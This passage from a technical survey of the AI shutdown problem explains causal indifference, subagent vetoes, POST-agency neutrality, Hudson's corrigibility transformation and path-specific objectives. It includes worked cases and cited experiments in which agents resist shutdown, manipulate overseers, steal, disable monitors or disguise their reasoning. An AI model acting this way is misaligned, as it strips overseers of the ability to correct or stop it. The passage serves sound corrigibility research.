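In reality the ticket pays only when people try to press and the die lands on a. If ε is one in a million, that happens 3 times in 10 million.

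The agent would also pay up to 0.35 for a ticket on the opposite malfunction, in which nobody tries to press the button and it goes down anyway. It would sell, for just over 0.5, a promise to pay 1 if the button does what people intend. A trader with ordinary beliefs could sell the agent both malfunction tickets for almost 0.5 in total, buy the promise, and make a nearly certain profit of almost 1.

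The agent would not learn from these losses. It may know exactly how the button works, but its utility leaves out the worlds in which it loses. It would bet sensibly on people's intentions alone, because the intervention doesn't change what causes those intentions. For example, it would pay up to 0.3 for a ticket on whether people will try to press.

### People who resist when the button fails

Taylor's second failure is more dangerous. The normal term describes a world in which the button stays up even if people push it. If people see that the button has failed, they may try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs, and the agent has reason to prevent them from doing so.

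Suppose the project is worth 6, and people who find the button stuck cut the power, which reduces the project's value to 0. If there is a 0.3 chance that they try to press the button, the normal term averages 4.2. Giving up 0.5 to make sure that nobody cuts the power would raise the term to 5.5. So the agent gives up real value to prevent something that would otherwise happen 3 times in 10 million.

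In the causal graph, the intervention removes every arrow into the button. But people's intentions also affect the project through the power supply, and the intervention leaves that path in place. So the agent still has an instrumental control incentive over people's wish to stop it, though not over the button.

People would rarely suffer if the agent could wait for the button to fail before acting. But installing a hidden power supply or winning people's trust takes time, so the agent may do these things in advance, and they then affect people whatever the die shows. Once it has persuaded people never to cut the power, they may not want to press the button either.

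Taylor considered telling people not to resist if the button failed, but thought this brittle and unrealistic. She thought both failures occurred because the agent ignores almost all of the real probability, which distorts how it relates the button to human behavior. She was unsure whether any form of indifference could avoid this.

### Keeping the overseer able to judge

An agent that obeys every request can still do harm if people don't know when to make one. *Human Control* therefore defines a "shutdown instructable" agent by three properties:

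- **Obedience:** the agent shuts down if an intervention sets the request to "shut down".
- **Vigilance:** people request a shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect continuing to be worse than stopping.
- **Caution:** shutting down at any request would leave people with an expected utility of at least zero, where zero is a neutral outcome.

Without caution, an agent could make itself so indispensable that even vigilant people would never want to stop it. Together, the three properties guarantee that people don't lose on average. When continuing would be worse than stopping, vigilant people ask the agent to stop, and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. People's expected utility is therefore at least what it would be if the agent always shut down, and caution ensures that this is at least zero.

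Both forms of indifference can achieve this, but causal indifference requires less of the situation:

| | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to obey | Must survive every first action that is best for the normal goal | At least one obedient policy must exist |
| Possible requests | Both requests must be possible under every policy | No requirement |
| Vigilance | Pursuing the normal goal must keep people vigilant | Optimal policies must keep people vigilant |
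| Caution | Shutdown must be harmless under every policy | Shutdown must be harmless under optimal policies |
| Result | Obeys requests that can arise under its policy | Obeys even requests that would never arise |

The first row differs because a causally indifferent agent, unlike a utility-indifferent one, chooses its first action taking into account the utility it would lose if it were unable to obey. The second row differs because an intervention can impose a request even if the agent's policy would have prevented people from making one.

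The proof uses a penalty k for failing to shut down after a request. Suppose the expected normal reward always lies between −6 and 6, and any disobedient policy fails to shut down at least 1 time in 100. A disobedient policy then scores at most 6 − 0.01k, while an obedient one scores at least −6, so any penalty above 1,200 makes obedience the better choice.

A penalty on disobedience, however large, does not guarantee vigilance, which the proof has to assume for both designs. An appendix to *Human Control* gives a case where this assumption fails. An overseer is equally likely to want the agent to shut down or continue, and accurately reports which they want unless the agent manipulates them. If manipulated, they sometimes fail to request a shutdown they need, which gives them a utility of −4. The agent gets a small bonus, γ, for manipulating.

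Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the overseer and then follow whatever instruction they receive. The causally indifferent agent gets the highest possible score, γ + 1 + β, where β is the weight on obeying a shutdown request. The overseer's expected utility is −1/4, which is worse than the zero they would get from a shutdown. This harm is a side effect of behavior that raises the agent's score for other reasons, not of an attempt to prevent the request, much as the recommender showed a flattering item for its other merits.

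*Human Control* compares these designs with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries to infer and satisfy a person's preferences. In one example, a person wants one of three options, and the agent can manipulate them into reporting the next option on the list. An agent that knows about this shift can reverse it and choose correctly, but one with the wrong model of how manipulation affects the report chooses wrongly and leaves the person with an expected utility of −2/3. Leaving the person alone and following their report would have given 2/3 under either model.

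The most direct solution is to maximize the normal reward among policies that satisfy all three properties. But vigilance and caution both depend on the person's true utility function, and designers who could write that down would have much less need for a shutdown button. *Human Control* suggests approximating both properties instead, for example by having AI advisers debate a plan's merits and by penalizing effects that are hard to reverse.

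### Two planners with a veto

Causal indifference adds the two utilities, so a large enough gain in one can outweigh any loss in the other. John Wentworth and David Lorell's *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024) replaces the sum with a negotiation between two subagents inside the AI. One maximizes U_N and plans as if an intervention will keep the button unpressed, while the other maximizes U_S and plans as if an intervention will press it. The AI takes an action only if both agree, and otherwise takes a default action.

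Each subagent is certain that the button will end up in the state that favors it, so both agree that whichever is right will control the AI afterwards. Until then, the veto protects the option of shutting down. Suppose the default action gives 0 under U_N and −1 under U_S, while an unstoppable machine would give 2,006 and −1,000. An agent that maximizes the sum of the two utilities prefers the machine, which totals 1,006, to the default, which totals −1. With a veto, the shutdown subagent rejects the machine because it is worse than the default under U_S.

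Wentworth and Lorell are least confident that the AI won't manipulate the button. A commenter tried to construct a counterexample from three equally likely scenarios. Both utilities are 0 in scenario A, where people press the button, and in scenario B, where they don't. In scenario C, where the AI controls the button, U_N is 6 and U_S is −6. The table shows what each subagent expects from the two plans for scenario C.

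| Plan for scenario C | U_N, conditioning on no press | U_S, conditioning on a press | U_N, with no press imposed | U_S, with a press imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 0 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Leave it up | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

If the subagents condition on the button's state, both want to leave the button up in scenario C, so they agree to manipulate it. Wentworth replied that the subagents would intervene on the button's state instead. Each subagent then counts all three scenarios whichever plan the AI follows, so neither gains from the choice of plan.

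The same discussion returned to Taylor's problem of bad bets. Wentworth accepted that the AI would make such bets and suggested adding a third subagent with ordinary beliefs, which would care only about making money in the AI's internal betting market. This subagent's trades would correct the AI's odds, but Wentworth didn't know whether adding it would also give the AI a reason to influence the button.

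Another commenter asked whether the shutdown subagent would veto removing the button. Wentworth agreed that it wouldn't, because it expects the button to be pressed regardless. The hope is that the normal subagent won't bother to remove a button it expects to stay unpressed. The proposal isn't meant to make the AI maintain the button or protect its operators, so the AI wouldn't particularly care if the operators died as a side effect of its work.

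A commenter on the proposal worried that the AI would copy itself without the part that carries the button's signal. Wentworth answered that each subagent wants an accurate signal because it expects the signal to favor it. That gives the AI a reason to keep the sensor working, but not to let people reach the button, so it might be indifferent to the button being sealed in a vault.

The veto can block useful work. If doing nothing is the best outcome for the shutdown subagent, it will veto everything else. It might also block an investment that costs 1 now and returns 10 in every later period, because it expects a shutdown before the returns arrive. Wentworth replied that a loss under U_N need not be a loss under U_S. But designers would still have to find a shutdown utility that permits useful work and rejects work that nobody could stop.

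Either subagent could also threaten to veto everything unless it got more control. If designers extended the method to many possible instructions, with a subagent for each, agreement could become very unlikely. With 1,000 subagents that each had an independent 1 percent chance of vetoing a plan, only about 1 plan in 23,000 would avoid a veto.

### Moving the intervention to people's intentions

Taylor's failures arise because the intervention separates the button from the people who press it. Designers could therefore intervene one step earlier, on whether people want to press. In *Stop button*, a 2021 post, a writer called tailcalled proposes an objective of this kind:

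$$\mathbb{E}[B \mid do(\text{people want to press})] + \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid do(\text{nobody wants to press})],$$

where B is 1 if the button goes down and the agent shuts down, and 0 otherwise.

The ticket on a failed button is now almost worthless to the agent, as it should be, because the agent expects the button to work if people want to press it, and the ticket can't pay if nobody wants to. The agent also has no reason to stop people from cutting the power in the world where it pursues U_N, because people don't want to stop the agent there. Disconnecting the button would lower the first term, so the agent has a reason to keep the button working and within reach.

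The agent may even go too far in making sure the button is pressed when someone wants it pressed. Since a person might trip on the way to the button, the agent could monitor everybody and press it itself as soon as it was sure someone wanted it pressed. It would also have a reason to keep people alive so that they could say they wanted to stop it, even if their lives were terrible. The designers must decide whose wishes count, because if the agent had to wait until nobody on Earth objected, it would never do its normal work.

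The objective still doesn't cover everything the agent causes. The agent can receive full utility for shutting down while drones it built earlier carry on with its plan, because the shutdown utility B covers only the agent itself. A shutdown utility that also covered the drones would help.

The agent also makes a new kind of bad bet, because it now treats people's wishes as unrelated to its own behavior. Suppose a plan has a 90 percent chance of causing a visible disaster, after which people would almost certainly want to stop the agent. With equal weights, the agent would pay up to 0.45 for a ticket that pays 1 if the disaster happens and nobody wants to stop it. It also has no reason to avoid the disaster merely because people would object, so any concern for what they think of its work has to come from U_N.

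Nate Soares, lead author of *Corrigibility*, raised a related objection in the comments on *Stop button*. He imagined an agent that alarms people with its preparations and then locks them away from the button, reasoning that they want to press it because of what they saw, not because of an intervention. tailcalled replied that imposing a wish people already have changes nothing, so the lock would still lower the first term. Training would also include cases where the imposed wish happened to follow alarming behavior, and the agent would learn to leave the button accessible in those cases.

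But Soares doubted that such training would carry over to the real world. An agent that understood people well enough could notice that their wishes never responded to its behavior during training. It might scare them to find out which wish the designers had imposed, although tailcalled denied that training would encourage this. And if their wishes did respond, the agent could conclude that it was no longer in training and was in a situation its objective had never covered.

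A later post, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, extends the idea from one button to many kinds of instruction by rewarding a causal connection between what people want and what happens. This makes the agent more responsive to people's wishes, but setting those wishes by intervention still cuts them off from their causes. Moving the intervention from the button press to people's wishes therefore restores the link between wanting to stop the agent and stopping it, but removes the effect of the agent's actions on whether people want to stop it.

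## Can the intervention be placed on stopping times or on refusing updates?

An agent that plans as if something outside the world had set its shutdown button, or its operators' wishes, misjudges how people will behave. Two recent proposals intervene on neither. One fixes the weight the agent gives each possible shutdown time when it plans. The other lets the agent refuse any change to its goal and scores each action as if the agent had refused.

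### Fixing the weight of each shutdown time

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents that have no preference about when people shut them down. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent reliably picks the better of two trajectories of the same length, but picks at random between trajectories of different lengths, however good or bad each one is.

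Outside training, an agent rarely chooses a length outright. It chooses actions that make some lengths more likely than others. Thornley compares this to an ice cream shop where a wheel picks the flavor. A customer with no preference among the flavors won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel, and an agent with no preference among lengths won't pay to make one of them more likely. Under some further consistency conditions, Thornley proves that the agent chooses the action a that maximizes

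$$\sum_l w_l\,u_l(a),$$

where u_l(a) is the expected utility of a given that the agent's life has length l, and w_l is a fixed weight. An ordinary agent would use the real probability of each length, which depends on a. The intervention point is therefore the distribution of shutdown times, and the weights are the imposed value. The agent can still have accurate beliefs about how its actions affect shutdown.

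The table shows three of Thornley's cases, with equal weights on early and late shutdown. In the first, an agent that only wants paperclips learns that people intend to shut it down, and resisting would take time it could use to make one paperclip. In the others, an agent earns dollars for its user.

| Choice | Chance of early shutdown | Value if early | Value if late | Real expected value | Neutral agent's score |
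|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Take $1 now | 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invest for $3 later | 1% | 0 | 3 | 2.97 | 1.5 |
| Work | 1% | 1 | 101 | 100 | 51 |
| Steal | 99% | 2 | 102 | 3 | 52 |

An ordinary agent would resist shutdown, because resisting makes a longer and more productive life likely. The neutral agent allows shutdown, because resisting means making one fewer paperclip whether its life is short or long. It can still make long-term investments. Agents with utility indifference also invest, but as if nobody will ever press the button. The neutral agent's designers can choose how much weight it gives to early shutdown.

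The last two rows show the drawback. Stealing brings in an extra dollar at either length, so the neutral agent steals, although the theft will almost certainly get it shut down and costs the user $97 on average. Thornley replies that the agent still lets people shut it down, and they can then retrain it to avoid theft.

Neutral agents can still take care to avoid accidents. Designers can define a trajectory's length by when the shutdown signal arrives, so a collision with a car doesn't shorten it. A robot that collects trash will then wait for a gap in the traffic, because if it were wrecked it would collect nothing in its remaining steps.

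### When survival is evidence

The weights are fixed, but each u_l is an average over the cases where the agent's life has length l, and the agent can influence which cases those are. This happens because Thornley's agent conditions on the length. Causal indifference avoids it by intervening on the button instead.

Suppose the agent earns $2 in its first two steps, and a coin determines whether its third step will be worth nothing or $3. If the step is worth nothing, people leave the agent running. If it is worth $3, they shut the agent down beforehand 80 percent of the time. The agent could build a robot in advance that lowers this figure to 20 percent. The average when shutdown comes early is $2 with or without the robot. But the robot raises the average when shutdown comes late from $2.50 to $3.33, so the agent would pay up to about 42 cents for it. Thornley expects such arrangements to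 cost more than they gain in most cases. He adds that the agent will use the cheapest method it can find and won't pay extra to hide it, so people will probably notice.

Survival can also be evidence that an agent is powerful. Suppose the paperclip agent reasons that if it resists and survives, it must be powerful enough to make 10 paperclips in the second step. Resisting then scores 5, compared with 2 for allowing shutdown. Surviving after a feeble attempt would suggest even greater power, so the agent might expect to make 11 paperclips. It would then prefer the feeble attempt, which in Thornley's example raises its chance of survival only from 10 percent to 10.01 percent.

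Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that the agent treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed. Suppose people have already sent the command in the investment case, and the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of lasting another step. With equal weights, it still invests and gives up a dollar it could almost certainly have earned. Hudson concludes that the approach can reduce performance and doesn't ensure that an agent is corrigible, or accepts correction.

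Thornley's framework contains a partial reply. Designers choose the weights, so they could give the longer life a weight of one in a million, and the agent would take the dollar. But they have to choose before anyone knows when the command will come, and a length that deserves almost no weight after an early command may deserve a great deal if no command comes. Alternatively, length could be counted only until the command arrives. Operating after it then wouldn't lengthen the agent's life, but the agent's neutrality about length would give it no reason to obey the command.

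### Training agents to vary the length of their lives

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, train agents with a reward that shrinks when they repeat a length. An agent plays the same small grid many times, collecting coins before it shuts down. One cell contains a button that delays shutdown. In run i, a coin of value c earns

$$\lambda^{\,N-\frac{i-1}{k}}\;\frac{c}{m},$$

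where N is the number of earlier runs with the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, suppose the first four runs were all long. A fifth long run multiplies the reward by 0.81, while a short one multiplies it by 1.23. The agent can't remember earlier runs, so it can't alternate on purpose. Its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as much as that length allows.

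Thornley and colleagues measure neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice, which is 1 if it picks each of two lengths half the time and 0 if it always picks the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value the agent collects, given the length it chose. After about 131,000 runs, agents trained this way scored 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness. Agents with an ordinary reward nearly always pressed the button and scored 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness.

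Outside a grid, designers may not know m. In a test without the division by m, neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither length was worth more than ten times the other. A neutrality of 0.5 corresponds to a split of about 89 to 11.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to neural networks, using 976 grids for training and 200 unfamiliar ones for testing. According to an October 2026 update of the paper, the neutral agents were 11 or 17 percent more useful than ordinary ones on the unfamiliar grids, depending on the training algorithm. Ordinary agents did better on the training grids, so the random choices may have kept the neutral agents from memorizing those grids.

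The update also replaces the earlier language-model results, which had partly depended on the order of the options. In the new experiments, four language models learned to choose between shutdown times in written scenarios. Their neutrality was between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with at most 0.06 after conventional training.

A second test let the models give up points for a better chance of a later shutdown, a choice they hadn't met in training. In one scenario, a model summarizing a legal case can write a script that raises its chance of a late shutdown from 35 to 75 percent. Writing the script lowers the summary's score by 2 points whether shutdown comes early or late, but the expected score still rises from 5.1 to 5.5 because a late shutdown is more likely. Compared with conventional training, the new reward lowered the share of answers that gave up points to influence shutdown by 5 to 20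 percentage points. Where influencing shutdown brought little benefit, the share fell by 17 to 27 percentage points.

### Is neutrality worth its price?

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* compares a neutral agent to someone who decides not to pay taxes because they will have more money if they don't pay, whether or not they go to jail. That reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a stranger demands $10 to protect a parked car. He says refusing is a mistake because the owner would rather lose $10 than have a smashed windshield. A neutral agent has no such preference between lives of different lengths, so its reasoning is consistent.

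The user may still prefer the longer life. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short life or 100 coins in a long one. If it is neutral, it chooses each half the time and averages 50.5 coins. Thornley expects agents in the real world to be uncertain about the lengths, in which case they would stop choosing at random. But the lengths are also uncertain in the theft example, and the user still loses $97.

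Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on how strongly agents would otherwise resist shutdown. In an earlier theorem, Thornley shows that an agent will reliably prevent a press of the shutdown button if it satisfies several standard consistency conditions, doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, and prefers what would follow if nobody pressed it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that this leaves out the request to shut down. A dog that wants to eat something it has found on a walk may still drop it when its owner says so. Similarly, a request gives an agent evidence that people fear a disaster, which can change what it expects to happen if it continues. An agent that cares somewhat about human preferences will also distinguish between obeying a request and ignoring it. For the theorem to support fears of catastrophe, the agent would have to be badly confused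 about what people want or largely indifferent to it.

The same paper finds little experimental evidence that agents would resist in a catastrophe. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of math problems and told them partway through that a shutdown was coming. The three most capable models avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to comply lowered the rate to 0 and 2 percent in two of them, but only to 72 percent in the third. These models date from 2025 and no catastrophe was at stake, so the experiment is weak evidence either way about how a highly capable agent would act in a dangerous situation. Thornley intends his method for agents that turn out to be indifferent to people's wishes after attempts to align them, or to make them dislike resisting shutdown, have failed.

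### A free option to refuse

Hudson's corrigibility transformation is meant to make an agent accept updates without losing performance. An update here means any change to the agent's goal, including a shutdown, that people send through a channel they designated for such changes.

In Hudson's example, an agent has to reach a target. The direct route crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a detour leads to a button that disables such requests. An ordinary agent takes the direct route and refuses any request. If designers forbid refusals, it takes the detour to press the button. If they reward it for accepting requests, it loops back over the tile to trigger more requests.

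The transformation has five steps:

1. Give every action two versions, one that accepts updates and one that refuses them at no cost.
2. Predict the total value of the action under the original goal if the agent refuses updates and continues to pursue that goal.
3. Reward both versions of the action with this prediction.
4. Add a small bonus to the version that accepts updates.
5. Pay the reward after the agent has chosen but before the action runs, and have the agent maximize only that reward.

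If Q(s, a, refuse) is the prediction for action a in state s, and δ is the bonus, the reward is

$$R_C(s,a) = Q(s,a,\text{refuse}) + \delta\,[\text{the agent accepts}],$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the agent accepts and 0 otherwise. The intervention sets the agent's own response to "refuse" and leaves the tile, the button and the people as they are.

Suppose reaching the target gives a reward of 10 and each step subtracts 1. The direct route takes four steps and the detour six. If the agent accepts requests on the direct route, it has to stop after two steps half the time. The bonus is 0.1.

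| Route | Response to requests | Value under original goal | Reward after transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Refuse | 6 | 6 |
| Direct | Accept | 2 | 6.1 |
| Detour | Refuse | 4 | 4 |
| Detour | Accept | 4 | 4.1 |

The transformed agent takes the direct route and accepts any request. This result depends on the agent being able to refuse without penalty, even though it never does. Without that option, the detour would score 4 under the original goal and the direct route 2, and a reward based on those predictions would also be higher for pressing the button. When the agent can refuse without penalty, the detour protects nothing that refusing couldn't, so its two extra steps are wasted.

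### Why the reward comes early and the agent looks no further

The agent must be myopic, meaning it cares only about the reward for its current choice. If it also counted a reward of 6 from its next choice, it would have a reason to refuse an update that replaced its goal, since it might lose those 6 points and a bonus of 0.1 wouldn't make up for them. A myopic agent still considers the future of its task, because the prediction already includes the action's long-term results. In myopic training with human approval, a person supplies this prediction, while Hudson uses the agent's own.

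Giving the agent its reward before the action runs removes two other incentives. If the reward came afterwards, the agent could increase it by choosing an action that tampered with the program that calculates it, or by preventing people from interrupting an action halfway through. Neither can increase a reward the agent already has. Hudson proves that the protection against tampering holds even if training goes wrong and the agent comes to value the reward signal itself.

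The agent needs a component that predicts the value of refusing, even though its training is supposed to teach it to accept. When no update arrives, accepting and refusing have the same result, so the component can learn about both from either choice. For cases where an update does arrive, Hudson suggests letting some choices to accept count as refusals during training. The component might also steer the agent towards actions with predictable results, as a lone forecaster can. Hudson again proposes making two predictors compete to prevent this.

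### The theorem and its limits

Hudson's main theorem applies to any goal that places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. It shows that the transformed goal is corrigible, meaning that the agent would choose the same actions even if it knew its goal would survive every update sent through the designated channels. Until the first request arrives, an agent with the transformed goal also does as well by the original goal as an agent that pursues the original goal directly.

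The claim about performance assumes that an action has the same consequences whatever goal the agent has. This assumption fails if people learn the agent's goal and treat the agent differently because of it, but Hudson expects them to cooperate more readily with an agent that accepts correction. The reward formula also assumes that the original goal favors refusing. If an update would improve the agent's abilities as well as change its goal, designers can use the higher of the predictions for refusing and accepting.

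Hudson tested the method in two small grids. The first had two kinds of shutdown tile, only one of which was a designated channel. The agent was supposed to accept requests from the designated kind and disable the other. With the transformation, it usually did both. Agents with ordinary training, with small or large rewards for updates, or with a built-in rule to accept updates almost never did both.

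In the second grid, the agent earned rewards for picking either ripe or unripe fruit, but if it picked unripe fruit under supervision, an update made it pick only ripe fruit from then on. The transformed agent behaved most like one trained without updates. Agents given large rewards for updates did nearly as well, except that they often walked past ripe fruit to reach the supervised fruit and get updated.

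When Hudson described the transformed goal to language models in a prompt, the share of runs in which they disabled a monitor fell from 73.4 to 1.0 percent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3 to 0.1 percent.

The theorem doesn't rule out an agent blocking updates when doing so doesn't reduce what it earns. If the button lay on the direct route, the agent would still earn 6.1 whether or not it pressed the button. If the button lay on a shortcut that saved a step, the agent would take the shortcut and disable the requests as a side effect. Thornley describes a similar accident, in which an agent builds its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because the site is the most convenient. He recommends several independent ways to shut an agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance. Hudson recommends ensuring that disrupting the channels leaves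 the agent at least slightly worse off.

An agent might also build other agents that don't accept updates. Hudson's extension lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of any agents it creates, so that it loses nothing by making them correctable. The extension also subtracts a penalty, larger than any possible difference in predicted value, from every action that would create an uncorrectable agent. Designers must be able to identify those actions. Hudson suggests starting with any action that trains a neural network on an uncorrectable goal, but leaves a full definition to later work. If designers miss an action, the agent will take it whenever it scores highest. Thornley relies on the ease of copying, since an exact copy of a neutral agent is also neutral. To make a capable agent that wasn't neutral, the original would probably have to set up a new training process, which people could watch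 for.

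## What if only some causal paths are blocked?

Hudson's transformation fixes the agent's own response to an update. Designers can also leave the agent's choices open and stop an action's effect along one causal path from counting. The recommender's designers did this when they used the reader's opinion as it would be after the plain item. The item on the screen still affected clicks directly, but its effect through the reader's opinion no longer counted.

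### Ignoring one channel

Jessica Taylor formalized this idea, which came from Chris Olah, in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016). An AI takes an action A, which affects a quantity B. A and B together determine an outcome C, with utility U(C). The AI should maximize U(C) but ignore the effect A has on C through B.

Taylor's formula draws the action twice. Let d be the probabilities with which the agent really chooses its actions, and d′ an alternative that it is considering. An action A drawn from d determines B, and a separate action A′ drawn from d′ has all the other effects:

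$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}_{A\sim d,\;A'\sim d',\;B\sim P(B\mid do(A)),\;C\sim P(C\mid do(A'),\,do(B))}\,[U(C)].$$

The agent's behavior d is optimal if no alternative d′ gets a higher value while B still comes from d. Such a d is like an equilibrium in a game. At least one always exists, though the agent may have to randomize.

Suppose the agent outputs 0 or 1, an opponent sees the output and copies it, and the agent earns 1 point if the two differ. In reality it always earns 0. Always answering 0 isn't optimal under Taylor's rule, because with the opponent's bit held at 0, answering 1 would earn a point. Always answering 1 fails for the same reason. The only optimal behavior is to toss a fair coin. The agent then treats the opponent's bit as a separate coin toss, so the modified value is 0.5. If entering the game meant giving up 0.4 points, the agent would enter and lose 0.4 points every time.

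Taylor's main example is a game with a shutdown button, where B is whether the button gets pressed.

| Action | What happens to the button | Utility if pressed | Utility if not pressed | Real utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Stays up | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Goes down | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | People press it | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | Stays up | 0 | 9 | 9 |

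An ordinary agent destroys the button. Under Taylor's rule, the agent shuts down half the time and makes 10 paperclips half the time, so the button is equally likely to be up or down. Shutting down and making paperclips then each have a modified value of 5, compared with 4.5 for destroying the button and 2.5 for pressing it. The agent leaves the button alone, as intended, but its real utility is always 0 because it shuts down only when nobody has asked it to and makes paperclips only when people will respond by pressing the button.

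### Variables that an agent shouldn't steer

Taylor's agent has to randomize because its own behavior determines B. Farquhar and colleagues use a default action instead. If Z is the protected variable and ā the default, action a scores

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,U(a, Z_{\bar a})\,],$$

where Z_ā is the value Z would have had under the default. This is their path-specific objective, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the choice. In the copying game with a default of 0, the agent would always answer 1 and expect a full point, and it would still earn nothing.

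When an agent acts repeatedly, it can still affect Z through other variables even if the direct effect of its action on Z is blocked. For example, a recommender might build up a reader's loyalty, and loyal readers might drift towards more extreme opinions. The scoring model must therefore also cut the arrows into Z from any ordinary variable that the agent can change.

Farquhar and colleagues intend the method for "delicate" variables, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. Political opinions are an example, since ranking them may be unethical even if designers could do it. A market price may qualify because the law forbids manipulating it. The program that computes the agent's reward may also qualify, because the agent could alter it to escape any penalty.

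The method also requires the variable to be stable, so that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to the difference between safety and security in computing. Making users type out a command before they delete their files prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker. A path-specific objective suits variables that are protected against accidents but not attacks, because it removes the agent's motive to attack them.

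### The person on the path

In Farquhar and colleagues' main example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. If it goes the long way, the ice cream melts and the agent earns 1. The short way would earn 10, but somebody is standing on it beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and takes the short way.

Designers could prevent this with a penalty of 11 for barging, which would reduce the total to −1. The path-specific objective is for cases where nobody knows how to write such a penalty. Suppose the designers score each action with the person's position fixed at its current value. While the person is on the path, the agent gains nothing by pushing them, because they still block the way in the scoring model, so it goes the long way and earns 1. If the person has already fallen in, their current position is the river, so the agent takes the short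 way and earns 10.

The agent takes the short way even when it caused the fall. Farquhar and colleagues gave it a 1 in 10 chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes barged by mistake and then took the short way on purpose. They think this is often what designers want, because the agent adapts to changes in its environment without using the person as a means to an end. Going the long way also wouldn't undo the accident. After an accident, the short way scores −1 and the long way scores −10, including the barging penalty.

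Definitions of intention support the distinction. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) explain in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that an agent intends an outcome if it would be willing to act differently were that outcome guaranteed anyway. The ordinary agent intends the fall, because it would not need to push someone who was going to end up in the river regardless. The path-specific agent's push is a random error that its plan didn't rely on.

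But the example leaves out anything the agent could do for the person afterwards. Suppose the agent could pull them out onto the far bank, but the delay would lower the ice cream's value from 10 to 9. The agent's score excludes any effect on the person's position, so the agent would walk past. If leaving them in the water did a further 20 points of harm, walking past would bring the true total to −21, compared with −2 for a rescue.

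Accidents also raise the average reward. The agent that sometimes acts at random earns 1.43, while one that makes no mistakes earns 1. Including the barging penalty lowers the accident-prone agent's score to 0.9, below that of the agent that makes no mistakes. Designers who trained several agents and kept the one with the highest reward before the penalty would therefore favor the accident-prone one, although no agent had a motive to push anybody. Taking the short way after an accident is reasonable if the agent can't help the person and nobody rewards it for having accidents.

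### Why experiments can't supply the score

Farquhar and colleagues need a simulation to compute these scores whenever the action changes a variable that affects the outcome along both a blocked path and an open one.

Suppose half of a recommender's users return the next day, whichever item they saw first. Everyone who returns changes their opinion, and nobody else does. A returning user clicks 10 times with the new opinion but would click 4 times with the old one. The designers want the recommender's objective to count users returning but not their change of opinion.

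Scoring the flattering item against a default of the plain item requires knowing how often users would click if they returned as they do after the flattering item but held the opinions they would have had after the plain one. If the same users return after either item, they all have the new opinion, and the flattering item scores 5 clicks per user. If the two items bring back opposite halves of the users, everyone who returns has the old opinion, and the flattering item scores 2. The plain item scores 5 in both cases, so it ties in the first and wins by 3 in the second.

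No experiment can tell these cases apart, because a user who sees one item first can't also see a different item first on the same day. In the records, half the users return and change their opinions after each item. A simulator gives a definite answer only because its programmers made an assumption about who returns.

### Cats, pandas and click records

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) proposes a simpler way to protect a user's opinions, by rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. Koen Holtman's example shows how this can help. A recommender chooses five posts, and the user leaves at the first link they don't click. They click a link to a cat post with probability 0.5. They click the first link to a panda post with probability 0.4, but reading it makes them so fond of pandas that they click every later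 panda link.

Five panda posts get 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average and five cat posts get about 0.97, so an ordinary recommender shows pandas. With the user's opinion of pandas held fixed, the five panda posts score only about 0.66, so the recommender shows cats. But if every available post changed people's opinions, those opinions would change no matter which posts the recommender chose.

The outcome also depends on the data used to train the click model. A model trained on complete reading histories learns that people who click one panda post click all the rest, so it predicts 2 clicks for the pandas and the recommender shows them again. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* therefore suggests training the model on data in which each user sees only one post. Holtman points out that this leaves much less data to learn from.

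The causal influence diagram looks the same for both training methods. *Discovering Agents* (2022) concludes that such diagrams can give false reassurance and proposes adding to them the mechanisms behind each variable. Designers can then ask whether the agent's policy would change if people reacted differently to what they read. If panda posts stopped changing readers' tastes, a recommender trained on complete histories would learn to show cats, which means that it had been exploiting that effect. A diagram without these mechanisms is reliable only if the mechanisms of variables other than the agent's decisions don't depend on other mechanisms. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) also notes that the right nodes and arrows for a real training setup are often ambiguous.

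### A protected opinion with an unprotected twin

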